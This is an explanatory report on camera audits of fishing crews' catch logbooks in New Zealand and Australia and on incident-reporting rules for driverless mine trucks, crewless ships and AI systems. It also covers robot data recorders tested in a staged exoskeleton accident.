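Sensors on the fishing gear can detect when the crew is setting or hauling, so that an onboard computer records that part of the trip. In New Zealand's government trial, which began in 2019, crews sent the footage to the ministry by courier each month on encrypted drives, and the Ministry for Primary Industries (2023) explains that only it held the key. The current system uses two to four cameras per boat and sends the footage ashore over the mobile phone network. *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024), a briefing for the fisheries minister, describes how software then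 matches the footage to the boat's electronic logbook and picks a random sample, with more from fisheries that endanger rare species. Reviewers write down what they see, and the ministry compares this with what the crew reported.

The crew can watch the pictures on a screen in the wheelhouse but doesn't control which hauls the reviewers see. Checking a fairly small sample can therefore give the crew a reason to record every haul accurately. Australian reviewers aim to check 10% of each boat's hauls. If a crew leaves one dolphin out of the logbook in each of ten hauls, there is about a 65% chance that reviewers will watch at least one of those hauls. If they notice only half the animals they could see, the chance that they spot at least one of the unreported dolphins is about 40%.

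### Before and after in Australia

Australia introduced cameras in two fisheries in July 2015. One catches tuna and swordfish off the east coast on long lines of hooks, and the other catches small sharks in gillnets off the south coast. Emery and colleagues compared logbooks from the six years before the cameras with logbooks from the first two years after. They used only boats that had fished in all eight years, 28 in the tuna fishery and 16 in the gillnet fishery, so that boats joining or leaving could not distort the result.

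| Crews' own reports | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks** | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Target fish discarded | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species discarded | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| **Gillnet fishery, per 1,000 metres of net** | | |
| Target fish kept | 12.7 | 14.6 |
| Unwanted species discarded | 2.2 | 2.0 |
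| Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |

The study had no comparison group of boats without cameras, but reports of the fish that crews kept partly make up for this. Officials already checked those fish when the boats landed, so crews had little opportunity to misreport them. Reports of kept target fish barely changed in the tuna fishery, and the rise in the gillnet fishery was not statistically significant. But reports of discarded tuna and swordfish roughly doubled, and reports of seabirds rose ninefold. If the boats had encountered more fish, the kept catch should have risen too. Seabirds and dolphins could have become more common even if fish did not, but they breed too slowly for their numbers to grow that fast.

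Crews also seem to have responded to what managers said they cared about. The gillnet programme was set up mainly to improve reports of dolphins and sea lions, and those reports rose more than tenfold. Six months in, managers told the industry they would tolerate incomplete reports of discards, and reported discards of unwanted species did not rise.

Checking the video may matter more than having the camera. Emery and colleagues cite a pilot project in Palau, in the western Pacific, which put cameras on tuna boats without random audits or feedback to the crews. Crews on boats with cameras reported no more discards than crews on boats without them. The two countries' fisheries differ in other ways, but Palau's crews had less reason to expect that anyone would compare the video with their logbooks.

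### New Zealand's official figures

New Zealand began its main rollout of cameras on fishing boats in August 2023 and finished it in May 2025. The government has published several comparisons between what crews reported with cameras on board and what the same boats had reported since 2018. The April 2024 figures come from Newsroom's *Govt urged to protect seabirds on the brink of extinction* (2024) and RNZ (2024), and the 2025 figure comes from the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*.

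| Change in crews' reports | February 2024 | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times | 6.8 times | 6.1 times |
| Albatross interactions | 3.7 times | 3.5 times | Not given |
| Volume of discarded fish | Up 30% | Up 46% | Not given |

The dolphin figure more than doubled in about two months, although only a few more boats had joined. The figure probably depends on a small number of animals, especially as one net can catch several dolphins at once. Tiffany Bock of Seafood New Zealand, the industry association, made this point in the Otago Daily Times article *Dolphin catch increase could be 'random'*, but also agreed that fishers were reporting much more carefully. A year later, the figure was still above six, which random variation alone is less likely to explain.

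Some of the largest increases came from tiny starting figures. Bolger reports that recorded discards of snapper from set nets rose 250-fold, to 1.3 kilograms per haul. That implies an earlier average of about 5 grams, so crews had rarely recorded these fish. Recorded discards of spiny dogfish, a small shark that crews were already reporting in quantity, rose by only 61%. In *The value add of cameras*, Seafood New Zealand complains that a 950% increase can mean about one extra fish per haul. The complaint is fair if people read the figure as a measure of damage to the fish stock, but the increase is also a sign of how incomplete the old logbooks were.

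Journalists can also misread the figures. Newsroom wrote that boats were catching and killing albatrosses at a rate "350 percent higher than previously reported". If the official figure means 3.5 times as many reports, the increase is 250%. The official figure also counts interactions, which can include birds that the crew released unharmed.

The most recent official figures cover October to December 2025, when 222 boats had cameras. Fisheries New Zealand, the government agency that runs the programme, recorded footage of 13,839 fishing events and reviewed 3,169 of them. A fishing event is one setting and hauling of the gear. The reviewed events made up over a fifth of those with footage and about 9% of the 35,774 events that all commercial boats reported. Crews had reported 93% of the protected-species captures that the reviewers found.

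Since crews don't know which hauls reviewers will watch, the 93% should be a reasonable guide to the rest of their filmed hauls, but it is a poor guide to boats without cameras. It is also too high if crews are more likely to leave out captures that reviewers can't see, such as an animal that falls out of the net before it reaches the deck.

### Better reporting or more dead birds?

Reports could rise because crews caught more birds or because they reported a larger share of the birds they caught. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes if something else changed at the same time. The best evidence comes from a smaller New Zealand trial, which had boats without cameras for comparison and, on some trips, a government observer who counted the birds independently.

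*Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial* (Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham, 2020) covers boats that catch snapper on long lines off the north-east coast. Nine of them carried cameras voluntarily from late 2016. The table shows how many seabird captures crews reported per million hooks.

| Boats and trips | Before the trial | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
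| Camera boats, no observer | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Other boats, no observer | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Camera boats, observer aboard | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| Other boats, observer aboard | 76.0 | 9.7 |

Reports doubled only where a camera was the new check. The other boats reported fewer birds, though their reports should have risen if birds had become more common around the fishing grounds. On trips with observers, the camera boats reported about as many birds as before, though those reports should also have risen if the boats had started catching more. This pattern strongly suggests that crews were recording birds they would previously have left out.

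Some of these rates are based on small counts. Observed trips on camera boats produced 11 birds before the trial and five during it, and the last figure in the table comes from only two. After adjusting for season, location and differences between boats, Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham estimated that cameras increased reporting by a factor of 1.6 among the volunteers (plausible range 0.9 to 2.9). With the whole fleet included, the factor was 2.2 (1.4 to 3.8).

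Five of the trial's boats also fished for a deeper-living species called bluenose. On trips without observers, these boats reported no seabirds over about 3.1 million hooks before the trial and 26 over about 660,000 hooks during it. The researchers left these boats out of their model because the data were too patchy, but the boats probably caught some seabirds before the trial without reporting them, since they set nearly five times as many hooks then.

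The trial probably understates the effect cameras would have on boats whose owners did not volunteer. Before it began, those boats reported about 33 times as many birds per hook when an observer was aboard as when one wasn't. After some adjustments, the estimate was nearly 13 times, with a plausible range of 4 to 42. For the volunteers, it was less than two. Some of the difference may come from sending observers to places with more birds, but the other crews appear to have left more captures unreported.

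The change in the logbooks had practical uses. New Zealand officials had already allowed for underreporting in their estimates of the harm to protected species, and they say the new reports broadly match those estimates. The reports are still more useful than a correction factor because they show when and where captures happen. Fisheries New Zealand began sending some tuna boats a daily summary of seabird captures so they could move away from the worst areas. In October 2024, it also brought in stricter rules requiring these boats to either shield their hooks or combine bird-scaring lines, weighted lines and setting at night. Newsroom had reported that officials originally preferred a much weaker option. The camera figures came out just before the decision, but it isn't clear how much they influenced it.

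### What reviewers miss

Reviewers make mistakes too, although the audit treats their counts as correct. In *Video observation of the FMA 1 bottom longline fishery*, Middleton and Abraham (2024) tested five reviewers from a later stage of the snapper trial. Whenever one of them found a seabird, the other four watched the same haul without being told it contained one. Two reviewers found more than 90% of the birds, but another found fewer than half.

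Even these results may be too favourable, because a haul was rewatched only if the first reviewer had found something, so any haul in which that reviewer missed every bird was left out. In an earlier round, the project had also rewatched hauls in which the first reviewer found nothing. *Video observation of the FMA 1 bottom longline fishery in 2018–19 and 2019–20* reports 51 captures on footage that several people watched, 20 of them on sections where the first reviewer had seen none.

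A reviewer who misses birds makes crews look more honest than they are, because a bird that neither the crew nor the reviewer records doesn't count as a discrepancy. But crews don't know who will review their video, so even imperfect checks may keep their reports accurate. *Protected species capture interactions* (2023), a comparison of data collection methods for Fisheries New Zealand, found that crews' reports agreed reasonably well with estimated captures when cameras were aboard, even if nobody had assessed the video. Without a camera or an observer, crews reported fewer captures than estimated, although the estimates seemed too high.

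### Observers, exempt boats and cost

Unlike a fixed camera, a human observer can lean over the side, ask the crew a question, or cut out a fish's ear bone to find its age. EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring* lists such biological samples, along with lengths and weights, as the main gap in camera data. Australia phased out observers in its gillnet fishery when the cameras arrived, but brought them back in 2017 for this reason.

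Observers covered only about 3% of the hooks in New Zealand's snapper fishery. They need a bunk and food, and on a small boat the skipper may have to leave a crew member behind to make room. Crews also behave differently when watched, so a few observed trips can be a poor guide to the rest. A permanent camera may change crews' behaviour too, but it would do so on every trip, which is mostly what the government wants.

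New Zealand's camera coverage still has large gaps. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *On-board cameras for commercial fishing vessels* exempts set-net boats shorter than eight metres, trawlers longer than 32 metres and boats that trawl for scampi, a small lobster. Observers cover more than half of the deepwater fleet's catch, but many small boats have neither cameras nor observers. Some owners have also given up the fishing methods that require a camera. A boat that had used both set nets and lobster pots, for example, could keep only the pots and avoid being filmed. If such owners had more to hide than the rest, the boats still using the filmed methods would look better than the old fleet even if no crew had changed its habits.

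Bolger's briefing forecast that the cameras would cost about NZ$15.3 million a year, or NZ$60,000 for each of the 255 boats then expected. Watching the footage would make up NZ$2.6 million of that, slightly less than storing it. The observers the cameras were replacing had cost up to NZ$5 million a year.

### Who may see the footage

Fishers object to the cameras because a boat is also their home, sometimes for months. The ministry accepts that even footage of lawful fishing could damage a company's reputation. A bill to amend the fisheries law would prevent the public from obtaining the footage, but in June 2026 the government postponed it until after that year's election. Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) attributes the delay to tens of thousands of public submissions against the bill, and Tukaki's *Fisheries Bill Dead in the Water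 Stalls as Public Backlash Forces Retreat* (2026) also describes mounting opposition.

Bock says the public would lose only the pictures, because the ministry would keep publishing the number of captures. That would protect fishers' privacy and still leave a useful record. But outsiders could no longer check the reviewers' counts, and the snapper trial found that one reviewer could miss half the birds. Letting independent researchers rewatch a random sample of the footage in confidence would solve most of this problem and still protect fishers' privacy.

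A separate proposal would let boats switch their cameras off at anchor and on the way to and from port. This is a reasonable request from people who live aboard, but a crew could wait until the camera was off to throw unwanted fish overboard. Other countries are still extending the requirement. In November, Heath (2026) reported in *England to require cameras on large fishing vessels to protect marine life* that English law would make cameras compulsory on large boats.

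### Letting software choose what people watch

Most footage shows nothing of interest. In the snapper fishery, crews reported no seabirds in more than 99% of fishing events, so software that could filter out footage without seabirds would save reviewers a lot of time. New Zealand budgeted NZ$5 million for AI research and development up to mid-2025, and Bolger expected AI to reduce the amount of footage that boats record, send and store. Neither that briefing nor the agency's figures for late 2025 include an accuracy rate for AI review, so neither justifies replacing random checks with AI.

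If nobody watches the footage the software rejects, missed captures go unnoticed, and a small check may not find them. Suppose the software sorts 10,000 hauls and discards 9,000 as empty. Reviewers watch 300 of the discarded hauls, chosen at random, and find no animals. Up to about 1% of the discarded hauls, or 90, could still contain a capture. If only one haul in a hundred contains a capture, the software could have missed most of them. Reviewers would need to check a much larger sample, or test the software on footage known to contain animals.

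That footage has to be labelled carefully. If developers train a model on labels from a reviewer who misses half the birds, the model may learn to ignore the same birds, and it will then score well when they test it against that reviewer. Middleton and Abraham's repeated reviews would make better training material, and their report discusses reusing the footage for training.

### What would change on machines with no crew

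The chance that a regulator will check the logs could change how controllers, managers and companies report, because they decide which events count as incidents, but it won't change what a driverless truck records. Without a tip-off, an inspector at the Jimblebar mine could have found the incidents filed as "financial" by comparing a random tenth of the trucks' logs with the safety reports.

Such an audit would need the features that seem to have worked at sea: records the company doesn't control, a sample it can't predict, and consequences for leaving things out. It would be harder to set up than the fishing audit, because Fisheries New Zealand owns the cameras and decides what they film, while a mining company or its supplier usually designs the truck's log. A company that expects an audit could therefore decide to record less.

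Companies may also respond differently from skippers. One instruction from head office could improve the reports from a thousand trucks at once, or it could narrow the definition of an incident so that the reports match the logs. The fishing studies can't show which is more likely, because they measured what individual crews wrote about their own catch.

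## Which failures must be reported when nobody is hurt

A regulator can compare a company's logs with its incident reports, as New Zealand does with fishing boats, only if a rule specifies which events the company must report. Safety rules are mostly about injuries, so it can be hard to tell how they apply to a driverless machine at an empty site. A hypothetical event makes the rules easier to compare.

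Suppose two driverless trucks collide at night on a private road at a remote site. The nearest person is ten kilometres away. The repairs will cost $2 million. A few hundred litres of diesel leak onto the ground but don't catch fire. A controller sees that both trucks have stopped, and a recovery crew reaches them an hour later.

| Rules | Is a report due? | Who reports, and how fast | Would the public see it? |
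|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian mine safety law | Probably | The mine, immediately | Only if the regulator chooses it for a summary |
| US mine safety law | No | Nobody | No |
| US crash reporting order | No, because the road is private | Nobody (on a public road, the manufacturer or operator, within five days) | No (on a public road, yes, with some details removed) |
| EU AI Act | No | Nobody | No |

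### Western Australian mines

Until March 2022, Western Australian mine managers had to report any "potentially serious occurrence", meaning an event that hurt nobody but in their opinion could have caused serious injury. The regulator's summaries of mines' reports from those years include two collisions like the invented one, in which a driverless truck hit another after rain.

The Work Health and Safety Act 2020, which has since replaced that law, requires immediate notice of a "dangerous incident", an event that "exposes a worker or any other person to a serious risk" from an immediate hazard such as a fire or a spill. Read literally, this definition excludes a collision ten kilometres from the nearest person. But regulations can add other kinds of event, and the regulator does hear about vehicle accidents that hurt no one. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*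 describes a light vehicle that ran into the back of a road train, causing "significant damage but no injuries", and a machine that rolled 4.8 metres backwards before its operator steered it into a wall.

All four incidents in that digest involved a vehicle with somebody in it, so they don't settle whether a mine must report a collision between two empty trucks. A cautious mine operator would report it, but one who wanted to avoid attention could argue that the rules didn't require it.

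### US mines

An American mine operator must phone the federal regulator, MSHA, within 15 minutes once it "knows or should know" that an accident has happened, according to *Immediate notification* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The definitions in eCFR include a mine's private roads as part of the mine and list twelve kinds of accident. None of them is a vehicle collision or property damage in general, so the truck collision is not an accident under these rules. Mines must also file a written form, but it would not record the collision either, because it covers accidents, injuries and illnesses, according to eCFR's *Preparation and submission of MSHA Report Form 7000-1*.

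Eight of the twelve kinds of accident on the list don't require anyone to be hurt or trapped. They include a burst of coal or rock that disrupts mining for more than an hour, and damage to a shaft hoist that interferes with its use for more than 30 minutes. But two wrecked trucks could close a haul road for a whole day without meeting any of the definitions. The list dates mostly from 1977, when every haul truck had a driver who might be hurt in a collision, so a separate entry for collisions would have seemed less necessary.

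A fire could make the collision reportable, but at a surface mine the rule covers only "an unplanned fire not extinguished within 30 minutes of discovery". If the diesel burned unseen for an hour and went out ten minutes after the recovery crew found it burning, the fire would not have to be reported under this rule.

Without an accident or an injury, these rules don't require the mine to investigate or to leave the wreck undisturbed. The collision also wouldn't affect MSHA's injury rate, which is the number of cases multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours employees worked. A driverless truck has no driver whose hours or injuries could be counted.

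### Public roads and oilfield roads

On a public highway, the company would have to report the same collision even though nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report within five days if a vehicle with an automated driving system crashes and any vehicle involved has to be towed away. If the crash doesn't meet any of the five-day criteria but probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, the report is due by the middle of the following month. The order covers manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named, and they must report a crash even if they have only heard an unverified allegation of it. Penalties can reach about $139 million for a related series of violations.

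But the order covers only crashes on a "publicly accessible road", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers only vehicles made "primarily for use on public roads". A mine truck too wide for a highway lane would therefore be outside the order wherever it crashed.

Whether a driverless truck crash must be reported can depend on the road where it happens. In the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, Kodiak's driverless trucks carry fracking sand for Atlas Energy Solutions on private oilfield roads. The vehicles are adapted highway trucks, and Kodiak is one of the companies NHTSA has named. If two of the trucks collided on a fenced private road, the order would not require a report. If they collided while crossing a public highway and one needed towing, Kodiak would have five days to report it, even if the cause was the same. A private road with no gate, which ranchers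 and contractors also use, would be harder to classify.

Other American rules don't fill this gap. An ordinary oilfield isn't a mine under MSHA's rules, because the oil is liquid and nobody works underground to extract it. OSHA, the general workplace safety agency, requires employers to report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes. A company might have to report the spilled diesel under environmental rules, but a spill report would include little about why the trucks collided.

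Manufacturers have a separate duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) notes. A collision on a private road could reveal a defect, but NHTSA would learn of it this way only if the manufacturer accepted that the truck was defective, which is often what an investigation is meant to find out.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act seems to cover the collision better than the American rules do. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including "serious harm to property or the environment". Under Article 73, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report a serious incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The authority must then notify the European Commission, but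 the article doesn't require either body to publish the report.

However, Article 73 applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 73 is not one of them (amended text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Road vehicles were already on that list, so the reporting duty covers neither a mine truck nor an adapted highway truck. Many mine trucks also may not count as AI, because they follow maps and fixed rules.

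EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that the European Commission must still write safety requirements for AI in machines into the EU's separate machinery law by August 2028. These could cover an autonomous anti-collision device, for example. But according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission will add them to an annex of health and safety requirements, which deals mainly with how manufacturers design and build machines. A duty to report incidents after a machine is sold might not carry over to the machinery law.

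The start date is also later than first planned. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. The amendments did not postpone Article 73, but they postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for certain uses of AI and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Presumably nobody has to report a serious incident under Article 73 before those dates. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their designs change significantly.

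The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the amendments. The guidance on serious incidents was also late. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the amendments.

### The same event at sea

Suppose two crewless cargo ships collide in open sea, both stay afloat, and a little fuel leaks out. The new code for autonomous ships from IMO, the UN shipping agency, cannot by itself require anyone to report the collision, because it is voluntary. IMO plans to bring in a mandatory version in 2032.

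An older rule, the International Maritime Organization's mandatory Casualty Investigation Code, already counts "the involvement of a ship in a collision" as a "marine casualty", whether or not anyone is hurt. Each ship's owner would normally have to report the collision to the country where the ship is registered, under that country's law and deadlines.

That country has to investigate only a "very serious" casualty, which means a death, the total loss of a ship or severe damage to the environment. An accident involving a ship without a crew is much less likely to kill anyone. If the damage is repairable and the spill is small, the authorities can decide not to investigate, as Australia's transport investigators did with the driverless ore train collision. The public might then learn very little, even if the owners reported everything they were supposed to.

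### Seven choices

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, dams and pesticides, to find lessons for reporting on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots. They describe seven choices that anyone setting up such a system has to make. These choices apply just as well to driverless trucks, and the last column below gives one way a regulator might make them for machines at remote sites.

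| Choice | Options | For machines at remote sites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, workers, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Companies report to the regulator, workers to a separate body |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk went | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | Near misses and damage as well as injuries |
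| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for collisions, voluntary for most near misses |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open for companies, confidential for workers |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Published counts and occasional audits |

Wei and Heim warn that one system rarely achieves both policy goals, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for what they report. The last column therefore has two channels.

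Who is allowed to report matters most at an empty site. Wei and Heim recommend inviting reports from everyone likely to know something, as American pesticide reporting does with farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and others. After a driverless truck collision, this might include the recovery crew, the mechanic who straightens the frame and an engineer at the software supplier. Most mandatory rules rely on the company to report itself, so a mechanic who sees the same damage three times in a month may have no obvious place to report it.

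Aviation has the best-known system for reporting problems confidentially. Pilots and others can report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Driverless trucks would have a further difficulty, because many of aviation's reports come from people who were on the spot and a driverless truck has no one in the cab.

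Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, and an estimate from other research that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They count damage to property as harm, so by their definition the truck collision is a harmful event, and any night when the two trucks stopped a metre apart would be a near miss.

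Mandatory reporting usually has a high threshold of death or serious injury. Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in the main American database of problems with drugs and medical devices because the law requires them to. But an unclear or badly placed threshold lets companies avoid reporting. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, so companies didn't report thefts even when the criminals had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Similarly, when NHTSA investigated suspected defects in cars, manufacturers told it that the problems were not safety-related, but one of them later recalled its vehicles for the same problems.

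### Public databases of AI incidents

Several organisations run public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database is probably the best known. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide whether to include it. The database accepts incidents that damage property, so the truck collision could qualify if the trucks used AI, but somebody outside the company would have to know about it first.

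Wei and Heim report that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases lack industry support and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident. People in civil society mostly hear about failures from the news, so failures that people witness are much more likely to be included.

One entry that fits this explanation well describes a security robot that rolled into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, DC, in 2017. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was trivial compared with two wrecked haul trucks, but office workers posted photographs online. The database lists the event as "Security Robot Drowns Itself in a Fountain". If the robot had fallen into a pond at a fenced mine, the database would probably not include it.

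One entry can't show how much the database misses. A better test would be to search it for each of the 53 driverless truck incidents that Western Australia's regulator summarised between 2010 and 2021. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. A missing incident wouldn't necessarily be an oversight, because editors could reasonably leave out trucks that use only conventional automation.

A database can record events the public didn't see if the people who hold the records contribute to it. Wei and Heim give the example of an American directory of dam incidents, which contains material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections.

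### Triggers based on what the machine did

Most of these gaps exist because the reporting threshold depends on who was hurt or where the machine was. Wei and Heim note that a threshold can instead depend on how a system behaved or whether somebody broke a procedure. The shipping rule works this way, since a collision meets its threshold whatever the consequences. NHTSA's order does so only in part. When a self-driving vehicle hits another vehicle or an object on a public road, the company must report even trivial damage. When another vehicle hits it, whether the company must report depends mostly on the consequences, such as an injury, a tow-away or more than $1,000 of damage.

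The table below applies four possible reporting triggers to the invented collision and to three real incidents at Western Australian mines, none of which hurt anyone.

| Incident | Machine touched something | Machine made an emergency stop | Machine left its permitted area | A person stopped it or took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two empty trucks collide | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| Light vehicle cuts across in front of a truck | No | Yes | No | No |
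| Drilling rig passes a line of cones | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped trucks drive off as operators board | No | No | No | Yes |

The most obvious trigger, contact with another vehicle or object, would require a report only for the invented collision. The rig would not have counted as leaving its permitted area, because the control system had the wrong boundary. The last trigger covers both incidents that the machines' own rules missed, but it works only when a person is close enough to notice. A regulator would therefore need several triggers, and a machine that went wrong on an empty site without hitting anything could still set off none of them.

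Triggers like these would at least leave less to the judgement of whoever fills in the form. Staff at the Jimblebar mine recorded many driverless truck incidents as "financial". If any unplanned contact were reportable, a contact with that label would still have to be reported.

### Would there be too many reports?

The usual objection to a low threshold is that the regulator would receive too many reports to handle. Jimblebar's driverless trucks had 866 recorded incidents per million hours, including about 381 lane breaches. As a rough estimate, if the 706 driverless trucks counted in Australia in 2022 had each run for 6,000 hours a year and had incidents at the same rate, there would have been about 3,700 incidents a year, including about 1,600 lane breaches.

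NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year under its order and estimates that each takes a company two hours. At that rate, the 3,700 truck reports would take about 7,300 hours, or fewer than four full-time jobs across the Australian industry. This estimate is probably too high for current trucks, because Jimblebar's figures come from early versions of the technology. It also leaves out the time the regulator would spend reading the reports.

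Reports of damage without injury are already a large part of what NHTSA collects. It expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for self-driving vehicles, and 2,615 of them (48%) will be monthly reports on less serious crashes. Companies spend a total of about 5,200 hours a year on these monthly reports, which seems a modest amount of work for nearly doubling the number of crashes reported to NHTSA.

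Near misses are a harder case. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to collect reports of near misses, or of cases in which the automation had prevented a crash, because this would add to companies' burden. It also said that minor "fender bender" reports are less likely to give it something to act on. This is reasonable for an agency that uses the reports to look for defects. If near misses really were 300 times as common as harmful events, nobody could handle a full report on each one.

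A regulator doesn't need a full report on every emergency stop or lane breach. A mine could send a monthly count of them, along with the hours its trucks had driven, and write a full report only when a machine hit something or a person had to intervene. The regulator could then look into any mine where the count rose suddenly. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage for every fleet, because it doesn't intend its order to support comparisons between companies. A regulator that wanted to compare driverless and manned trucks would have to collect the hours each had driven.

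### Confidentiality and blame

Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. They can ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA publishes the rest every month, except for personal information. Consumer Reports objects to withholding the description because it often explains how a crash happened. Withholding it does make individual crashes harder to investigate, but a published count of collisions would be useful even if every description were secret.

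Fear of blame is a harder problem, because it can affect what a company records in the first place. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Shielding reports from courts has a drawback, since someone later hit by a truck may need them to show that the company knew about the problem.

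One compromise is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A court could still obtain the truck's log and the repair bill, but the company's own account of what went wrong would be inadmissible. Australia already gives similar protection to the reports its rail regulator orders operators to write about their own accidents. Regulators could then focus penalties on collisions that a company failed to report. Wei and Heim suggest that such penalties may be effective, though a regulator can impose them only if it can find out about the collision without the company's help.

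## Recorders, machine-written reports and tests for unseen failures

A truck's log can show a collision that the company never reported, but only if the truck recorded the relevant data and the file still exists when somebody asks for it. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and several groups of colleagues have proposed an equivalent for robots, called an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical to run a robot without one.

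### What a recorder should store

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a robot data recorder. The recorder can store sensor readings, camera pictures, battery level, wireless signal strength and people's commands. It can also store the control system's target position for each motor and the position the motor actually reached. Comparing the two would show an investigator whether a truck that failed to turn left had never steered or had steered but slid straight on. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder can't change how the robot moves.

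The recorder also stores the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. In an example from the draft, a wheeled robot turns left because of an obstacle on its right. The same record shows six infrared sensors at 0.05 and two at higher values, so an investigator can check the stated reason against the measurements. Each record includes both the recorder's time and the robot's time, because the two clocks may differ.

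Winfield and colleagues wrote the draft for robots that work among people in places such as homes and hospitals, and some of its settings wouldn't suit a mine. By default, the recorder stores movements every two seconds and a picture every ten. A haul truck at 40 kilometres an hour would travel about 22 metres between records and 111 metres between pictures.

When a recorder's memory is full, new records replace the oldest. This works well if people notice an accident at once, but at an empty site they may not start looking for weeks. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, but at Fukushima the push pipes lay in the wrong order for more than three weeks. A machine at a remote site should either store several weeks of data or permanently keep the minutes around every emergency stop and loss of signal.

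The draft also makes all the operating data optional apart from times, record sizes and error checks, so a recorder that stored little more than the time would comply. The robot's version number is optional, and the recorder keeps only one record of such details, so after a software update an investigator might be unable to tell which version was running when an earlier failure happened. A driverless truck's recorder should store every change to the software and the map, since the map caused several of the Western Australian incidents.

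### A staged accident in Bristol

In February 2024, Winfield's team staged an accident to find out how much such a recorder would help. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted it out in a laboratory fitted with shelves and boxes. One played Paul, a warehouse worker wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms lift. In the scenario, Paul gets into a scuffle with a supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on working alone, and a colleague later finds him unconscious beside a box that has hit him in the face.

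The recorder took 12 readings a second from the exoskeleton and sent them by Bluetooth to a laptop. Two volunteer investigators, who hadn't seen the scenario, interviewed six people and then examined the data. The lead investigator was Carl Macrae, a professor who studies accident investigation.

They were confident that Paul fell because the exoskeleton lost power while he was lifting the box, since every reading had dropped to zero. They were right, as the organisers had planned a power cut as part of the scenario. Without the data they might have blamed Paul, whose manager thought he had been too upset after the scuffle to control the exoskeleton properly.

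The investigators were much less sure about the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggests that Paul didn't push Mike. But an unplanned fault kept the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors, which detect the wearer's attempts to move. The investigators couldn't rule out a push, and they recommended an alarm for when those sensors fail.

An all-zero record could come from a power loss or a faulty recorder. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this, although they earlier call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss". They propose adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry which means that the robot is switched on and working. This would let an investigator distinguish several situations that otherwise look alike.

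| What the recorder contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat continues, one sensor reads zero | The sensor or its connection failed |
| Heartbeat stops, the recorder's own clock continues | The robot lost power or its link to the recorder |
| No entries at all | The recorder failed, or somebody deleted the entries |

A heartbeat would also have helped to explain the blank stretches in the Pike River robot's video.

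Afterwards, the investigators said they should have read the data before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. They also saw a risk in doing so, since a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened. They found some of the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could replay them.

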